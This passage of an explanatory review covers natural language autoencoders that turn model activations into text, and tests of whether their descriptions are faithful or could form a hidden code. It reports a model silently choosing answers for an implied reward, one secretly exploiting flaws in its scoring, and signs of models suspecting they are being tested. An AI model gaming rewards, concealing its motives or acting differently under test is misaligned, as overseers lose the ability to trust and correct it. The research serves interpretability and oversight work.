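3. They subtracted the first result from the second and added the difference, at a chosen strength, to the model's own activation at the line break.

The last step works like concept injection, except that the vector comes from an edited description. Both reconstructions lack whatever the description failed to capture, so adding only the difference between them leaves that part of the real activation unchanged.

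With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked in only about half the attempts, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

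The experiment tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. It shows that the reconstructor turns the word "mouse" in a description into a direction that makes the model write about mice. That direction might have the same effect even if the model had planned nothing at the line break, or had planned something the verbaliser got wrong.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit contained no odd number for the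 model to repeat, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading of this result. The vector was made from a description that mentions a penalty, so adding the vector may work like adding a line to the prompt that penalises even numbers. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of output, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

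### Reliable themes and invented details

To test whether the descriptions become more informative during training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five kinds of task in which they could predict some of an activation's content. In one, the text gave clues to a user's gender or occupation. Scores rose in all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. A language model with the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing verbalisers than for showing that activations reveal something the text doesn't.

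The descriptions also include made-up details. One description of the rhyme quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another Claude model checked the descriptions that the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 produced for ordinary texts. It found that the text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details. Most false claims were on topic. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

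Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words. This may be because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information about the text, while the verbaliser makes up different details each time. Checking for repetition can't expose a systematic error, though, because the verbaliser would also repeat any error it had learned from Claude's summaries.

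These checks work only for claims about the text. When a description concerns the model's plans or suspicions, the text offers nothing to compare it with, so Anthropic advises looking for separate evidence. Researchers found such evidence in one case, when an early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for training examples that might explain the behavior, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

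It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions contained signs of this suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, and adding a vector for "this is a test" increased them. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that responded only to artificial wording would behave the same way, so the results don't confirm that the state is a belief.

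### Could the descriptions be a private code?

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could come to use words in ways that no reader would guess. If the verbaliser began every description of a poem with "furthermore", the reconstructor could learn to treat "furthermore" as a sign of poetry. Rewording the description would then destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change only slightly reduced the variance explained, and the reduction didn't grow during training.

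An independent test on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, gave a similar result. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another model reword the descriptions. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting the description of a different conversation did. Putting the same words in random order moved it 15.2 per cent as far, so the reconstructor relies somewhat on word order. One rewording in twenty did much more damage, for no apparent reason. The model that did the rewording belongs to the same family as the pair and might share some of its tendencies.

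Paraphrase tests can miss a code carried by a description's claims rather than its wording. For example, a verbaliser might describe every recipe as a railway timetable. The reconstructor could learn that timetables stand for recipes and rebuild the right activations. A paraphrase or a French translation would still be about a timetable, so the pair would pass the test even though every description was false.

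Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a pair. They trained two pairs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. One started from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

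| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged true after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |

The two pairs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training to reduce the rebuilding error made the ordinary descriptions less accurate.

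Part of the explanation may be that the false descriptions contained a little truth. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner trained a pair using only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last word, and it still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways the reconstructor could learn.

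Training did remove text that carried no information. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries, and the sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's descriptions within the first 12 per cent of the joint training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that changes with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not push the verbaliser to drop claims that help.

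Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Their ordinary descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so a larger model may also be less affected by a false start. Yet the pair for Opus 4.6 explained less variance (0.61) than theirs, which is another sign that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

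Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in 2026, under the name "cycle-consistent activation oracles", and was already cautious about what reconstruction shows. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his decoder did.

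Denamganaï tested the two abilities separately. He compared each description with eight alternatives by having the reconstructor turn them all into activations and checking which came closest to the real one. This gives the descriptions an advantage, since a human reader has no access to the real activation. When the alternatives described other conversations, the original description came closest in all 320 comparisons. He then made alternatives by changing a single claim in the original, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closest in only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, and with 35 conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 per cent.

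Geometry helps explain why a false claim barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's output is about 22 degrees from the true activation. Changing one word moves that output by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same average increase, 0.06 degrees, for a false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a claim becoming false.

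His test assumes that the original descriptions were true, which Zhang and Turner's results for the same base model make doubtful. If a description was wrong to mention trademarks, changing them to copyright would replace one error with another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to give a lower rebuilding error. Some of the poor result may therefore come from the verbaliser and not the reconstructor. In either case, a description could have a low rebuilding error and still contain a false claim.

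Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak connection between the truth of claims in a description and how well the activations could be reconstructed from it. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was on topic also increased the error more than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld argue that they would expect this pattern if reconstruction improves with closeness to the topic and true claims tend to be the closest.

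An invented description of a state illustrates the problem. It lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half is enough to identify the state. The second half explains what the state does, but the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector without it. If we replaced that explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Changing the state and observing the model's output could distinguish the two explanations, because they predict different effects.

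Šekrst and Geld therefore recommend presenting the two kinds of claim separately and marking every explanation as a hypothesis until it passes such a test. They add that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means matters most when a model hides its aims, but is also hardest to follow then, because researchers may have no other evidence.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and answers questions about it, such as what language the text that produced it is in. Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they know the answers, for example because an earlier instruction determined them. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, found that oracles did better when first trained on the simpler task of reconstructing the text around an activation.

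Training on known answers rewards an oracle for being right, which training on reconstruction doesn't do. But researchers can train this way only on content they can already establish, so for anything else they have to trust that the training carries over. A question can also suggest its own answer. Asking "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may push an oracle towards yes, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian without being asked has had no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

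They also compared these oracles, which were trained on descriptions, with others that had first learned only to reproduce up to 50 of the words before an activation. On these tests, the second kind often did about as well and took fewer resources to train.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

That result fits a common objection, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A decoder trained to predict the words near an activation may reconstruct the text the model is processing. A verbaliser receives only the activation, so anything it gets right about the text, apart from lucky guesses, must come from there. But once it has identified the text as a rhyme about a carrot, it can guess, as any language model could, that a rabbit is coming. It would then be reasonably inferring the model's plan from the rhyme rather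 than reading the plan from the activation. The initial training encourages this because it uses summaries that Claude wrote by guessing what a model would think about a text.

To rule out such guesses, researchers need to test for content that can't be inferred from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model that secretly exploited flaws in its scoring. With access to the descriptions but not the model's training data, an automated investigator discovered this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had only other tools. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it could have drawn the motive from its own weights instead of the activation. Denamganaï cites a 2026 study by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that decoders of this kind often report information from their own weights rather than from the other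 model.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applies verbalisers to copies of models that researchers have trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The verbalisers are trained on the original models, before they had secrets, so they can't have learned the secret word in training. Copies with different secrets receive the same user message, so the message can't reveal the word either.

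In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered copy and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the copies. Extra training on such differences improved the results, including for copies left out of that training. The researchers also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to widespread bad behaviour. It detected this less well than the best existing methods, but better than one that had no access to activations.

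The secret words are better evidence that a verbaliser can read an activation than either the rhyme or a low rebuilding error, because the researchers knew the answer and the verbaliser's own training hadn't included it. But they only test whether the verbaliser can recover a single word, not whether it can describe how the model uses it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests longer descriptions, using stories and marketplace scenes made from templates so that researchers know exactly what information each activation could carry. It also scores the descriptions with a second reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbaliser. Even in this test, a description counts as faithful if it matches what the activation contains, whether or not the model uses that information.
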